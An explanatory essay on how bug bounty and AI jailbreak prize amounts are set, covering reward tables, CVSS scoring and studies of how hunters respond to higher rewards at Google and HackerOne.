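# How bounty prizes are set, and what they say about how hard the task is

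## Bounties, prize competitions and what difficulty means

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Companies make these offers to learn about the flaws, known as vulnerabilities, before attackers use them. Google's programme dates from 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. HackerOne, a platform that runs programmes for other organisations, opened in December 2013, and the Pentagon announced a bounty in March 2016. More recently, companies that build AI models have begun to pay for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. They pay through bounties and through red-teaming competitions, which are time-limited contests where people attack an AI system to expose its weaknesses.

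Bounties and prizes range from a few hundred dollars to millions, but the amount is an unreliable guide to how hard the task is. A company might offer $50,000 for a jailbreak because it expects one to be hard to find. It might also offer that much because the flaw could do great harm, because the people able to find it are few and expensive, or because it wants publicity. An outsider can't tell from the amount alone which of these reasons applies.

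### Ways of paying

Organisers use three basic schemes. One is a standing reward, which pays for every qualifying finding as long as the programme stays open. OpenAI's bug bounty works this way. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the new maximum for an exceptional critical finding.

A prize for the first to reach a goal has one winner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, in this case five on biological safety. Everyone else could receive only smaller awards, at the company's discretion.

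In a ranked pool, contestants split a fixed total according to how well they did. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran in March and April 2025, had a prize pool of $171,800, and about half of it went to the people highest on the leaderboards. Contests often mix the schemes, and this pool included $300 bonuses for the first person to break a given model on every target in that week's set.

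### Posted rewards, realised rewards and totals

OpenAI's $172,000 is a posted reward, the sum an organiser advertises, and like many posted rewards it is a maximum. The realised reward is what the organiser pays for a finding. Anthropic posts "up to $35,000" for a new universal jailbreak, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets the payment on a sliding scale. HackerOne's *Importance of Bounty Tables* warns customers that the two figures can differ. It gives the example of a programme that advertises $1,000 to $3,000 for a critical flaw. Hunters start to hope for $3,000, but the payment will depend on severity, a rating of how much harm the flaw could do and how easily.

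The gap can be large. For its Chrome browser in 2024, Google (2025) counted 337 unique, valid reports and paid 137 researchers $3.4 million. The largest single reward was $100,115. Dividing the total by the number of valid reports gives roughly $10,000 each, a tenth of the largest. (The division is crude, since some valid reports may have earned nothing.)

Companies also like to announce the total they have paid. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $17.1 million that year, about 40% more than the year before. A total can rise because the company pays more for each flaw, because people find more flaws, or because the company opens a new programme, as Google did for AI that year. At one invitation-only hacking event in 2025, devoted to its cloud products, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. At another,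 with a mix of targets, it paid $566,000 for 107 reports, or about $5,300 each. These averages don't show that the cloud flaws were more than twice as hard to find.

### What difficulty means

Comparing a prize with the difficulty of a task requires a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on the prize. Here, difficulty means the expected skilled effort to a first success, measured in hours or cost, for a stated kind of searcher with stated tools. The number means little unless the searcher and tools are specified.

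How hard a task is depends heavily on the searcher. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates tasks by how long people need to finish them, so a "four-hour task" is four hours for the people it timed. The paper notes that these experts were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, but knew less about the code than a regular employee would, which lengthens them.

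The tools available can affect difficulty even more. In capture-the-flag contests, players solve security puzzles built for the occasion. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) complains that an organiser can spend months on a new puzzle, only for an AI model released the day before the contest to solve it at the first attempt. The same puzzle is then much easier for anyone with access to the model. Gray Swan's contest banned automation and required contestants to write every attack by hand, so its results are mainly evidence of how difficult manual attacks are.

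Difficulty also depends on what counts as success. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content.

Some measurements of this sort involve no prize. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which is about the same ratio. Difficulty can also be stated in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, among four leading models, the most expensive to jailbreak costs more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest. For two of the models, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.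 That figure is a lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher.

Difficulty in this sense is separate from harm. An administrator's password left in a public file takes a minute to find and may expose every customer. *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, an economics paper by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), models bug bounties with separate variables for the hacker's cost of effort, the criminal's gain from an attack and the vendor's loss, which may be much larger than the criminal's gain. The paper assumes that severe flaws take more effort to find than minor ones. This seems plausible on average, but the model can't show that it's true.

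Scarcity of skill is also different from difficulty. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in security work, lists excessive human effort, scarce expertise and the complexity of the problem as separate obstacles, though it acknowledges that complexity can cause the other two. Suppose a job takes an afternoon, but only forty people in the world can do it. The job is easy if measured in hours, but it may be very expensive because those forty people can charge what they like. Hours therefore separate difficulty from scarcity fairly well, while cost reflects both.

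Finally, the organiser has costs unrelated to the searcher's, because someone must check the reports, sort them and remove duplicates, which is known as triage. *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (HWSW, 2026), an article from a Hungarian technology site, describes how AI has sharply cut the cost of finding flaws in bulk, while the cost of checking false reports remains. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google went further and froze its bounty for open-source software (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). The freeze in effect cut the reward to zero, which does not mean that the remaining flaws take no effort to find.

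### When a search is worth starting

Why would anyone accept one of these offers? A simple entry condition covers most of it. A person takes part if

*pR* + *B* > *wh*

where *R* is the reward, *p* the chance that the organiser pays it to this person, *B* the value of anything else the person gets out of it (reputation, learning, enjoyment), *w* the value of an hour of the person's time and *h* the hours needed.

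Suppose the reward is $15,000, the chance of payment (*p*) is 2%, an hour is worth $100 and there are no other benefits. The expected payment is 0.02 × $15,000 = $300, which justifies three hours of work. Ignoring *p* and dividing $15,000 by $100 would give 150 hours, nearly four working weeks.

The number of hours a prize justifies also depends on what a person's time is worth and what else they gain by taking part. For a person whose hour is worth $25, the same prize justifies twelve hours. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) notes that Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, and their other options for earning money must have varied a great deal. If taking part is worth $500 in reputation or fun, the person on $100 an hour can justify eight hours instead of three. Gray Swan offered its ten most successful contestants fast-tracked job interviews, at the company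 and at the UK AI Security Institute, which for some people could easily have been worth more than the cash.

Gal-Or and colleagues use a similar condition. In their model, a skilled hacker's payoff from severe flaws is the chance that such a flaw remains in the software, times the chance of being first to find it, times the sum of bounty and reputation, minus the cost of effort. Only the winner gains reputation in their model, whereas *B* in the version above is not multiplied by *p* because learning and enjoyment come to losers as well.

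In an earlier study, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) also start from probability times reward. They note that every step of a search takes effort, but leave that effort out of their calculations because their data gave no reliable proxy for it. Organisers have records of what they paid and when, but usually no record of how long anyone spent looking, least of all the people who found nothing.

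### Why the chance of payment falls

Most bounties pay only for the first valid report of a given flaw. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, each of *N* searchers working equally hard has a one-in-*N* chance of being first, and *N* includes criminals looking for the same flaw. If there is a one-in-five chance that a severe flaw exists and ten people are looking, each has a 2% chance of being paid, the figure in the example. If ten more join, the chance drops to 1% and the prize justifies an hour and a half of work.

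The model also predicts how hard each person will try. A skilled hacker's best level of effort works out as

*K*(*R* + *r*) / (*Nc*)

where *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains, *r* the reputation that comes with winning and *c* a measure of how costly effort is. Doubling the number of searchers halves the effort of each, unless the organiser doubles what the winner gets.

The first outsider to report a flaw doesn't always win the prize, because the company's own staff may already have logged it. If that rules out half of the reports that would otherwise have won, the chance in the twenty-person case falls to 0.5%, and the prize justifies 45 minutes of work. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) lists duplicate and invalid reports among the ways bounties waste effort. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, most reports to Google don't lead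 to a product bug. Many of those reports are presumably poor, so a skilled hunter should do better than average. But many searches never produce a report, and *p* has to account for those too.

The chance of finding a bug also falls as a programme ages. Across 35 public programmes on HackerOne, Maillart and colleagues found that it fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so a programme ten times as old yields bugs at about 40% of the rate. Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one, and hunters moved on to newer programmes. Part of the decline is due to those departures, and part to greater difficulty, since the easy bugs are found first.

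In a ranked pool, rivals can reduce the reward. Gray Swan set aside $15,000 pots, each to be split evenly across all successful attacks in a given period, so nobody could know what an attack would pay until the period ended. In Gray Swan's own example, 3,000 successes would be worth $5 each. At the limit of 15,000 successes, each would be worth $1.

All this makes it hard to infer a task's difficulty from its prize. In the earlier example, a person has a 2% chance of winning $15,000 for three hours' work. If the organiser pays for every success, a success takes fifty such attempts on average, or 150 hours. But if nine in ten successes earn nothing because somebody else got there first, the chance of succeeding in three hours is 20%, and a success takes five attempts on average, or 15 hours. The first task is ten times as hard as the second, even though the prize, the chance of payment and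 the decision to take part are the same.

The organiser chooses the prize, *R*, usually without knowing *h*, and the entry condition doesn't prevent a company from offering $15,000 for an hour's work or for something no one can do. Expected difficulty is only one possible influence on the choice. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The new sum applied to the newer GPT-5.6 and also to GPT-5.5, for which the company had offered $25,000 in April. OpenAI may have learned that the task was harder than it first thought, but it may also have wanted more applicants or become more worried about the harm. The announcement gave no reason for the size of the increase.

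Organisers sometimes say that difficulty played a part in setting prizes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a contest in manipulating AI agents, the security company CrowdStrike offered prizes of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000 for three acts that it described as "escalating in difficulty and prize value". This is good evidence that each act was harder than the one before, but much weaker evidence that difficulty rose in proportion to the prizes. CrowdStrike didn't claim that the last act takes seven times as much work as the first, and a contest needs a grand prize however hard its last act is.

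## Building a reward table from the harm a flaw could do

CrowdStrike could rank its three acts by difficulty because it had designed the contest. A company with a standing bounty offers money for flaws it hasn't found, so it has little idea how long any of them would take to find. But it knows what each of its systems is for, and roughly how bad it would be to lose control of one. Companies therefore usually start from harm and publish a reward table, which lists payments by type of flaw and importance of the target.

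### From a list of assets to a sum of money

A company running a bounty first lists its assets, meaning the websites, apps and servers that outsiders may attack. HackerOne lets its customers use one reward table for all assets or set separate tables for particular ones. The company running the bounty also decides what to leave out. Google left jailbreaks out of the bounty for AI products that it announced in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that it did so because it thinks a vulnerability programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content.

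Next the company ranks the assets. Google's February 2025 rules for its web services put a domain in tier 0 if a critical flaw there could let an attacker take over a user's account or run code on the user's system. Tier 1 is for domains where a flaw could expose particularly sensitive data. Ordinary sites such as YouTube and Blogger make up tier 2. The sites of companies Google has acquired and other low-priority sites rank below tier 2.

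The company then defines levels of severity. Google sorts flaws by what the attacker gains, while GitHub has four levels, each with a short definition and a list of examples. A critical flaw puts a broad range of users, or a GitHub product itself, at direct and immediate risk, for example by letting an attacker run commands on a production server or get past the login. A high-severity flaw exposes very sensitive data but is usually narrower in scope. A medium-severity flaw exposes a limited amount of data, such as the titles of private discussions about a project's code. A low-severity flaw exposes very little, such as an error page that shows too much technical detail.

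With tiers as columns and severity as rows, the company puts a sum or a range in each cell. Part of Google's table looked like this:

| What the attacker could do | Most sensitive domains (tier 0) | Ordinary Google sites (tier 2) | Lowest-priority sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands on Google's servers | $101,010 | $75,000 | $1,337–$5,000 |
| Get round access controls to reach personal information | $31,337 | $13,337 | $500 |
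| Run code in a victim's browser | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200 |

In the bottom row, the same kind of flaw earns a hundred times as much on the most sensitive domains as on the least important sites. The attack might work in exactly the same way on both. (The odd figures are a joke: 1337 and 31337 are old hacker spellings of "elite", so it would be a mistake to read them as precise estimates of anything.)

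GitHub's table is simpler, with one sum for each level of severity. Since late July 2026 its public scheme has paid $250, $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000, and its invitation-only scheme $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and $30,000 or more. The old table gave a range for each level, which GitHub (2026) dropped because the ranges left researchers unsure what to expect and made extra work for its staff. GitHub pays the higher rates to people who have already sent it good reports and whom it wants to keep. The gap between the two schemes can't reflect a difference in harm, since a critical flaw is equally dangerous whoever reports it.

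The last step is to apply bonuses and deductions. Google multiplies the reward by 1.5 if the report is exceptionally good, meaning it includes a proposed fix and a root cause analysis, and halves the reward if the report is poor. It also reduces the reward if the attacker needs prior access to something of the victim's, if the victim has to do a lot for the attack to work, or if the flaw can't be exploited in practice. In one of Google's examples, an exceptional report of a way to run commands on the server behind its login page earns $101,010 × 1.5 = $151,515. Another of Google's examples is a flaw on an acquired company's site that works only after a million web requests. The reward starts at $500, drops to $200 because the attack is so impractical, and rises to $300 with the bonus for an exceptional report.

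Meta's *Payout guidelines* list a maximum reward for each type of flaw, such as $130,000 for taking over an account, and staff deduct from it for anything that makes the attack less dangerous. The maximum for leaks of personal data through its advertising tools is $30,000, and Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) lists required user interaction and prerequisites among the grounds for deductions. The guidelines leave the size of each deduction to the staff.

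### Who decides, and on what grounds

A panel of senior staff from Google's product security team meets weekly to set rewards, according to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*. They start with the most dangerous attack they can think of, even if the person who reported the flaw missed it. They usually rate a flaw lower if the attack depends on other, undiscovered flaws or on very unlikely behaviour by the victim. They also consider what kind of attack the flaw allows and how sensitive the service is. A quorum must agree on each reward before Google pays it, and when the panel is unsure about the harm, it pays the higher amount.

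Google adds that it bases rewards only on security impact, not on publicity or on legal or reputational risk. If that's right, publicity doesn't explain the size of the rewards this panel sets for individual reports. A company could follow the same rule and still choose the maximum in its reward table to attract attention.

At GitHub, at least two security engineers have to agree on the severity and the amount. They consider how complex the flaw is to exploit, how much it exposes and what share of users and systems it affects. For example, GitHub (2014) said when it launched the bounty that a script-injection flaw that worked only in the Opera browser, with less than 2% of GitHub's traffic, would earn less than a persistent one that worked in Chrome, with more than 60%.

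Other companies leave less to judgement. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, an engineer at GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, calculates a standard severity score for each valid report, and the score determines the payment. Colleagues check the score in an internal council, where at least two other team members must approve each proposal with a bug emoji (GitLab, 2021). Zoom built its own scoring system from yes-or-no choices. Its security manager, Roy Davis, says in Dark Reading's *Will Putting a Dollar Value on Vulnerabilities Help Prioritize Them?* that the aim was to "remove the subjectivity", and that Zoom uses the score only to set rewards.

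### Why an awkward attack earns less

Many companies pay less for a flaw if it is hard to exploit. In March 2025, Google's bounty for its Android apps offered up to $300,000 for a flaw that let an attacker run code inside one of the most important apps, such as Gmail, if the attack worked remotely and the victim did nothing. The maximum was $150,000 if the victim had to follow a link, $15,000 if the victim had to install a malicious app, and $9,000 if the attacker had to be on the same network.

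Harm depends on how many attacks would succeed as well as on how bad each would be. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover ways of misusing a product's ordinary features, therefore set rewards with a grid of impact against probability. A high-impact technique earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Prerequisites, such as having to guess a victim's ID, lower the probability rating.

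Google pays less for an attack that still needs something from the victim, such as installing an app, so a hunter can earn more by removing that condition. This usually makes the attack harder to build, because the hunter has to find another way past each obstacle. Someone who starts with a $15,000 attack on Gmail and removes every condition has probably put in much more effort, and can earn up to twenty times as much. GitHub's severity levels work similarly. Injecting a script into its website is a medium flaw if the site's content security policy, a defence that restricts which scripts can run, still holds. It is a high one if the attack gets past that defence, which in the current public scheme is worth $5,000 instead of $2,000.

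### How a severity score turns into money

The most common severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, owned by FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports security response teams. Companies can use it to fill in the severity side of a reward table. Version 3.1 gives a flaw a base score from 0 to 10 by adding a number for impact to a number for exploitability. For a flaw whose damage stays within the system's own security boundary, the formulas are:

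Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, that is, whether the attacker can read the data, change it, or stop the system from working. The other four letters stand for where the attack can come from, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part. The scorer picks a setting for each letter, and the specification gives its number.

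For example, an attack over a network might need no privileges or help from a user and cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each loss counts as 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. If the complexity is low, *AC* is 0.77 and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

If only the complexity changes, from low to high, *AC* becomes 0.44, the exploitability falls to 2.22 and the sum falls to 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", so the flaw drops a level. In GitLab's (2019) table, a critical flaw earned $20,000 and a high one $10,000, so a 17% drop in the score halves the payment.

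High complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so the attacker has to put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. More effort means a lower score. The other settings work the same way. If the attacker in the example had to touch the device, the score would be 6.8, which is only "medium" and would have earned $3,000. The newer version, CVSS 4.0, keeps the same bands, but Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows that it has separate settings for complexity and attack requirements.

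The CVSS base score leaves out some things that matter to a company. The US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes scores for known flaws, warns in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". FIRST lists the number of customers and the money lost in a breach among the factors outside CVSS's scope. This is one reason to have asset tiers as well as severity levels. GitHub prefers its own guidelines to CVSS.

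In practice, scores and payments are only loosely related. *On the Disconnect between CVSS Scores and Vulnerability Bounties*, a poster by Munaiah and Meneely, compares the two for 851 vulnerabilities in 28 products and finds a rank correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would mean that a higher score always went with a higher bounty. It also finds that 22 of the 34 criteria in companies' bounty guidelines don't appear explicitly in the CVSS specification. Pooling the products probably lowers the correlation somewhat, since one company may pay many times what another does for the same score. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a flaw's score, or anything else about it, from the size of its bounty.

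### Hard to find and hard to use

A bounty hunter may spend most of the effort behind a first success on finding the flaw. CVSS leaves out this effort, because FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. CVSS also rates an attack that works every time as low in complexity, whatever knowledge it takes.

Suppose one hunter finds a flaw in ten minutes by trying an old password, and another finds one after 500 hours of reading code. If an attacker could use either flaw over the network, with no conditions, to gain full control, both score 9.8. Under GitLab's 2019 table, each hunter would have received $20,000. The exploitability number measures only how easy a flaw is to use once someone knows about it, and both of these are easy to use.

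The two kinds of difficulty partly overlap, because hunters often have to show that an attack works before they are paid. Google expects a valid attack scenario with each report. Someone who finds a flaw that is awkward to use may therefore spend longer demonstrating it and earn less, as with the flaw that took a million web requests.

CertiK, a company that runs bounties for blockchain projects, separates harm from difficulty more explicitly than most. Its draft *Reward by Threat Level* rates a flaw by the consequences of a successful attack and "not by its novelty or the effort to find it". Staff work out what an attack could do and assign a threat level of critical, high or medium, which determines how the project pays. For smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, the top two levels have a published minimum and maximum, and the reward rises with the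 value at risk. For flaws in the blockchain network itself, each level has a flat sum, because nobody can reliably measure how much money a stalled network puts at risk.

Staff consider feasibility last. If the attack is much less practical than its full potential suggests, they move the flaw down one or more levels. They never use feasibility to move a flaw up or to adjust the reward within a level. In CertiK's example, a flaw could in theory cause a $1 billion loss, but exploiting it would take more capital than exists in the market. Staff first rate the flaw critical, then lower it to the level that fits the realistic loss. A flaw can therefore earn less for being hard to exploit, but how hard it was to find doesn't affect the reward.

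### The case for pricing by harm, and the case against

The best argument for harm-based pricing is that it ties the reward to what the company could lose. A company gains from a report by avoiding an attack, so it makes little sense to pay more than the attack would have cost. CertiK's rules apply this limit by moving a flaw to a lower level when the most that anyone could lose is less than the minimum reward for a critical flaw. Higher payments for worse flaws also give hunters a reason to look where the company has most to lose.

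A company can also state such prices in advance, since it can describe types of harm before anyone has found a flaw. Paying for effort would mean checking how many hours a hunter had spent, and slow hunters would earn more than quick ones. Intigriti argues in *How do I know I'm paying the right amount of bug bounty* that basing payments on CVSS makes them more standardised and less biased. Intigriti sells bounty programmes, so it has an interest in making the choice look straightforward, but nine of the hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* also argued that rewards should track severity.

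Harm explains the order of the rewards in a table much better than it explains their size. An attacker who could run commands on the server behind Google's login page might do far more than $101,010 of damage. Harm gives Google a reason to pay more for that flaw than for a leak of saved addresses, but it doesn't explain why the top reward is about $100,000 instead of $1 million, so other considerations have to set the general level. *Five Years of the GitHub Bug Bounty Program* (Turnbull, 2019) explains that GitHub raised its rewards at every level that year because it had compared itself with its industry peers and because severe flaws had become harder to find.

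The main objection to pricing by harm is that it can underpay long searches. At $100 an hour, the hunter who spent 500 hours on a flaw worth $20,000 did $50,000 of work, while the reward justifies 200 hours at most. A hunter who expected the search to take 500 hours would never have started, however much harm the flaw could do. Seven of the interviewed hunters said that a bounty table was a poor guide to what they would earn, partly because their earnings depended on how many flaws they expected to find. Three paid most attention to the rewards for low and medium flaws, mainly because they doubted they would find anything more serious.

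A flaw that takes honest hunters 500 hours to find will take criminals about as long, which somewhat reduces the danger to the company. But a criminal who expects to make $1 million from the flaw has reason to search much longer than a hunter who expects $20,000, and the company needs the hunter to find it first.

Companies can also raise their rewards as targets get harder to attack. Google says it tends to adapt its rewards over time, especially when it finds that some kinds of target have become harder, and the platform Bugcrowd bases its pricing partly on how well tested a target already is. These increases apply to a whole class of targets at once. They can also come very slowly, so an old table may not reflect how difficult the work is now. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* reports that the rewards in Google's main programme barely changed between 2013 and July 2024, when the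 company roughly tripled the top ones. Rewards can also go down. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that Google cut its rewards for Chrome flaws before restoring some of them in October 2026.

Google's abuse rules allow the panel to pay more for "unusually clever" findings, and GitHub keeps the right to give bonuses for exceptional work. But these payments come after the search is over, so a hunter can't count on them when deciding whether to begin.

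A grant addresses the problem more directly because it pays the hunter for looking. In 2018 GitHub gave a researcher a fixed sum to audit the permission checks in its programming interface. The audit found seven more flaws, according to Turnbull. GitHub chose this researcher because of a series of earlier reports on the same checks, and someone without that kind of record would still have had to start by earning rewards from the table.

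## Raising a reward to draw more searchers

A company that suspects its rewards are too low can raise them and see whether more reports arrive. Economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in the reward.

Suppose a company pays an average of $1,000 per bug and receives 20 bugs a month, for $20,000. It then raises the average reward by 50%, to $1,500. If the number of bugs rises by 10%, to 22, the elasticity is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, and the company spends $33,000 a month. Because it pays the higher price for all 22 bugs, the two extra bugs in effect cost $6,500 each. If the elasticity were 2, the company would receive 40 bugs for $60,000, and the 20 extra bugs would in effect cost $2,000 each.

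This kind of elasticity measures the change in findings, which are only loosely tied to effort. After the increase to $1,500, hunters might work 10% longer and find 10% more bugs, or they might work twice as long and still find only 10% more because the easy bugs are gone. The elasticity is 0.2 in both cases, but the remaining bugs are much harder to find in the second.

### Google triples its top reward

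The best evidence on how hunters respond comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Some rewards rose by a larger factor and others did not rise at all. The reward for unrestricted access to a database on the most sensitive domains went from $13,337 to $75,000, while the reward for a way to run commands on the least important sites stayed at $1,337 to $5,000.

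*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a paper by a team at Google, studies the effect of raising rewards using the company's own records. It covers 957 bugs, excluding duplicates, that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. It compares these with 367 bugs from 199 people in two other Google programmes, one for abuse of product features and one for open-source software, where rewards had stayed about the same since 2022.

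On average, Google received about 13 more bugs a month after the change than before it, an increase of roughly 37%. But the number might have been rising anyway, so the paper also uses a regression discontinuity design. This fits one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July on, and measures the gap between the lines at the moment of the change. If nothing else changed at that moment, the gap is the effect of the higher rewards. A related test checks whether the second line is steeper than the first, because effort that began in July might not produce a report until October.

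The paper calculates elasticities from the average sum Google paid per bug instead of the maximum in the reward table. The elasticity is 0.21 for all bugs and 0.24 for bugs of high or critical severity. It is 1.34 for "high-merit" reports, which Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good, and 7.24 for bugs in tier 0, the most sensitive targets. Read literally, these figures mean paying 10% more would bring in 2% more bugs overall and 72% more in tier 0.

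### How far to trust the estimates

The tier 0 estimate rests on very few bugs. Google received 0.33 a month before the change and 3.33 a month after it, or six bugs in eighteen months and then twenty in six months. The monthly rate rose 900%, while the average payment for these bugs rose 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626, so the elasticity is about 7.3. With such a small starting number, luck makes a big difference. If hunters had found nine bugs in the first period instead of six, the elasticity would have been 4.6, and if they had found three, it would have been 15. The paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44.

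The elasticity also depends on the formula. Percentage changes from a tiny base can be enormous, so economists often measure large changes against the midpoint between the old and new values. This method gives an elasticity of about 2.1 for tier 0 and 0.3 for all bugs. The response in tier 0 is still much stronger, but a company that expected an elasticity of 7.24 from its next increase would probably see a smaller response. The figure for high-merit reports isn't settled, since an earlier version of the paper put it at 2.16.

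The case for a causal effect is also strongest in tier 0, where the discontinuity design shows a statistically significant jump of about two bugs a month. The increase remains when the paper excludes all bugs in Google's Cloud products. This check matters because Google launched a separate Cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity could have attracted hunters by itself.

For all bugs together, the evidence is much weaker. The estimated jump is 13 bugs a month, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. A third test, which asks whether two separate lines fit the counts better than a single line, does find a break in July 2024. But without the Cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the programme, there is no overall increase at all. (Google offered a large grant to a small group of top hunters that December, which may have kept the later counts down.)

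The results for the other two groups are mixed. High-merit reports show a steeper trend after July but no clear jump, as one might expect if good reports take months of work. Bugs of high or critical severity rose by five to six a month on average, but neither the jump nor the change in trend is statistically significant. The higher rewards therefore probably brought Google more tier 0 bugs, but it's doubtful whether they increased the total.

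Even the tier 0 increase may be partly due to relabeling, because Google redrew the columns of its table when it raised the rewards. The top column had covered applications that permit taking over a Google account, and the new one covered tier 0 domains and anything with "global impact". Reviewers may therefore have begun to place more bugs in the top group.

The two comparison programmes help to rule out a general rise in bug-hunting at Google. Their monthly count rose by only 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5, and the gap between them and the main programme widened after July. The paper finds no similar effect when it treats either comparison programme as the one that raised its rewards. With only three programmes, though, this is little more than a visual check.

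Average payments are an awkward measure of price. In the comparison programmes, they rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the reward tables had hardly changed. Hunters may have found more serious bugs, or reviewers may have judged them more generously. If something similar happened in the main programme, higher prices account for only part of the rise in payments there, and dividing by the whole rise would underestimate how strongly hunters responded to price.

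### Who found the extra bugs

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* separates veterans, who had reported something to the programme before the increase, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the increase than before it, as expected, since some people leave every programme. Newcomers found a larger share of the bugs than newcomers had in the first half of 2024 or the second half of 2023.

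The veterans were nevertheless the main source of the increase in high-value bugs. They already knew Google's systems, and many may have been able to find such bugs all along but had better uses for their time. Some may have had promising leads they hadn't thought worth finishing at the old rewards.

The number of newcomers didn't rise much, but several of them found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. They may have been more skilled, worked longer hours or moved from other companies' programmes. The data don't show which explanation is right, because they don't cover what people did elsewhere.

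To explain these results, the paper distinguishes incidental researchers from professional ones. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a Google product, or look for bugs as a hobby. The reward has to be large enough to make reproducing and reporting the bug worthwhile, but raising it further hardly affects what they do. Professional researchers earn a large part of their income from bugs and care much more about the size of the reward. Since most participants are incidental, the elasticity for all bugs would be low, but professionals could make it high in tier 0. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't record which kind of researcher each participant was.

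If professionals moved to Google from other programmes, those programmes lost some of the effort that Google gained. To the team's knowledge, no major competing programme changed its rewards much during the study period. The elasticities therefore measure the response when one company raises its rewards relative to the rest. If every large company had tripled its top reward at the same time, fewer hunters would have had a reason to move, and the response would probably have been smaller.

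The study period also ended before AI tools for finding bugs became common. Because its results are about human effort, they are a poor basis for predicting how hunters respond to later changes, such as Google's cuts to Chrome rewards in 2026.

### Earlier estimates from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021) made what they describe as the first academic estimate of this elasticity in *Hacking for good*. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which cover more than 50,000 valid reports, to estimate how the number of valid reports a programme received in a month varied with the bounties it paid. They estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme.

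In the study's two main models, an increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the bounty is associated with 0.68 or 0.79 more reports a month. The median programme receives four reports a month, so dividing these figures by four gives elasticities of 0.17 and 0.20. At those rates, a programme that doubled its bounties would receive about one extra report every two months.

This is close to the 0.21 for all bugs at Google, but the agreement doesn't mean much, because Sridhar and Ng's link between bounties and reports is still a correlation. They use instrumental variables, a method meant to isolate a cause's effect by using only changes in the cause that come from outside. They do this for the number of new programmes and the time companies take to fix bugs, but not for the bounty itself. A programme whose remaining bugs are hard to find may pay more and still receive fewer reports,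 which would make money look less effective than it is.

They also had no reliable measure of severity, and say that they probably underestimate the elasticity as a result. Counting all valid reports equally could also have hidden a strong response among the most valuable ones, as the overall figure does at Google. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners cared little about price, while the best hunters, who had more opportunities, cared more. (Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes and so benefits from the paper's conclusion that companies with small budgets can still get value from one.)

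Like Maillart and colleagues, Sridhar and Ng find that older programmes receive fewer reports. They estimate that a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, a big difference given a median of four. They conclude that older programmes will receive significantly fewer reports unless they raise their bounties.

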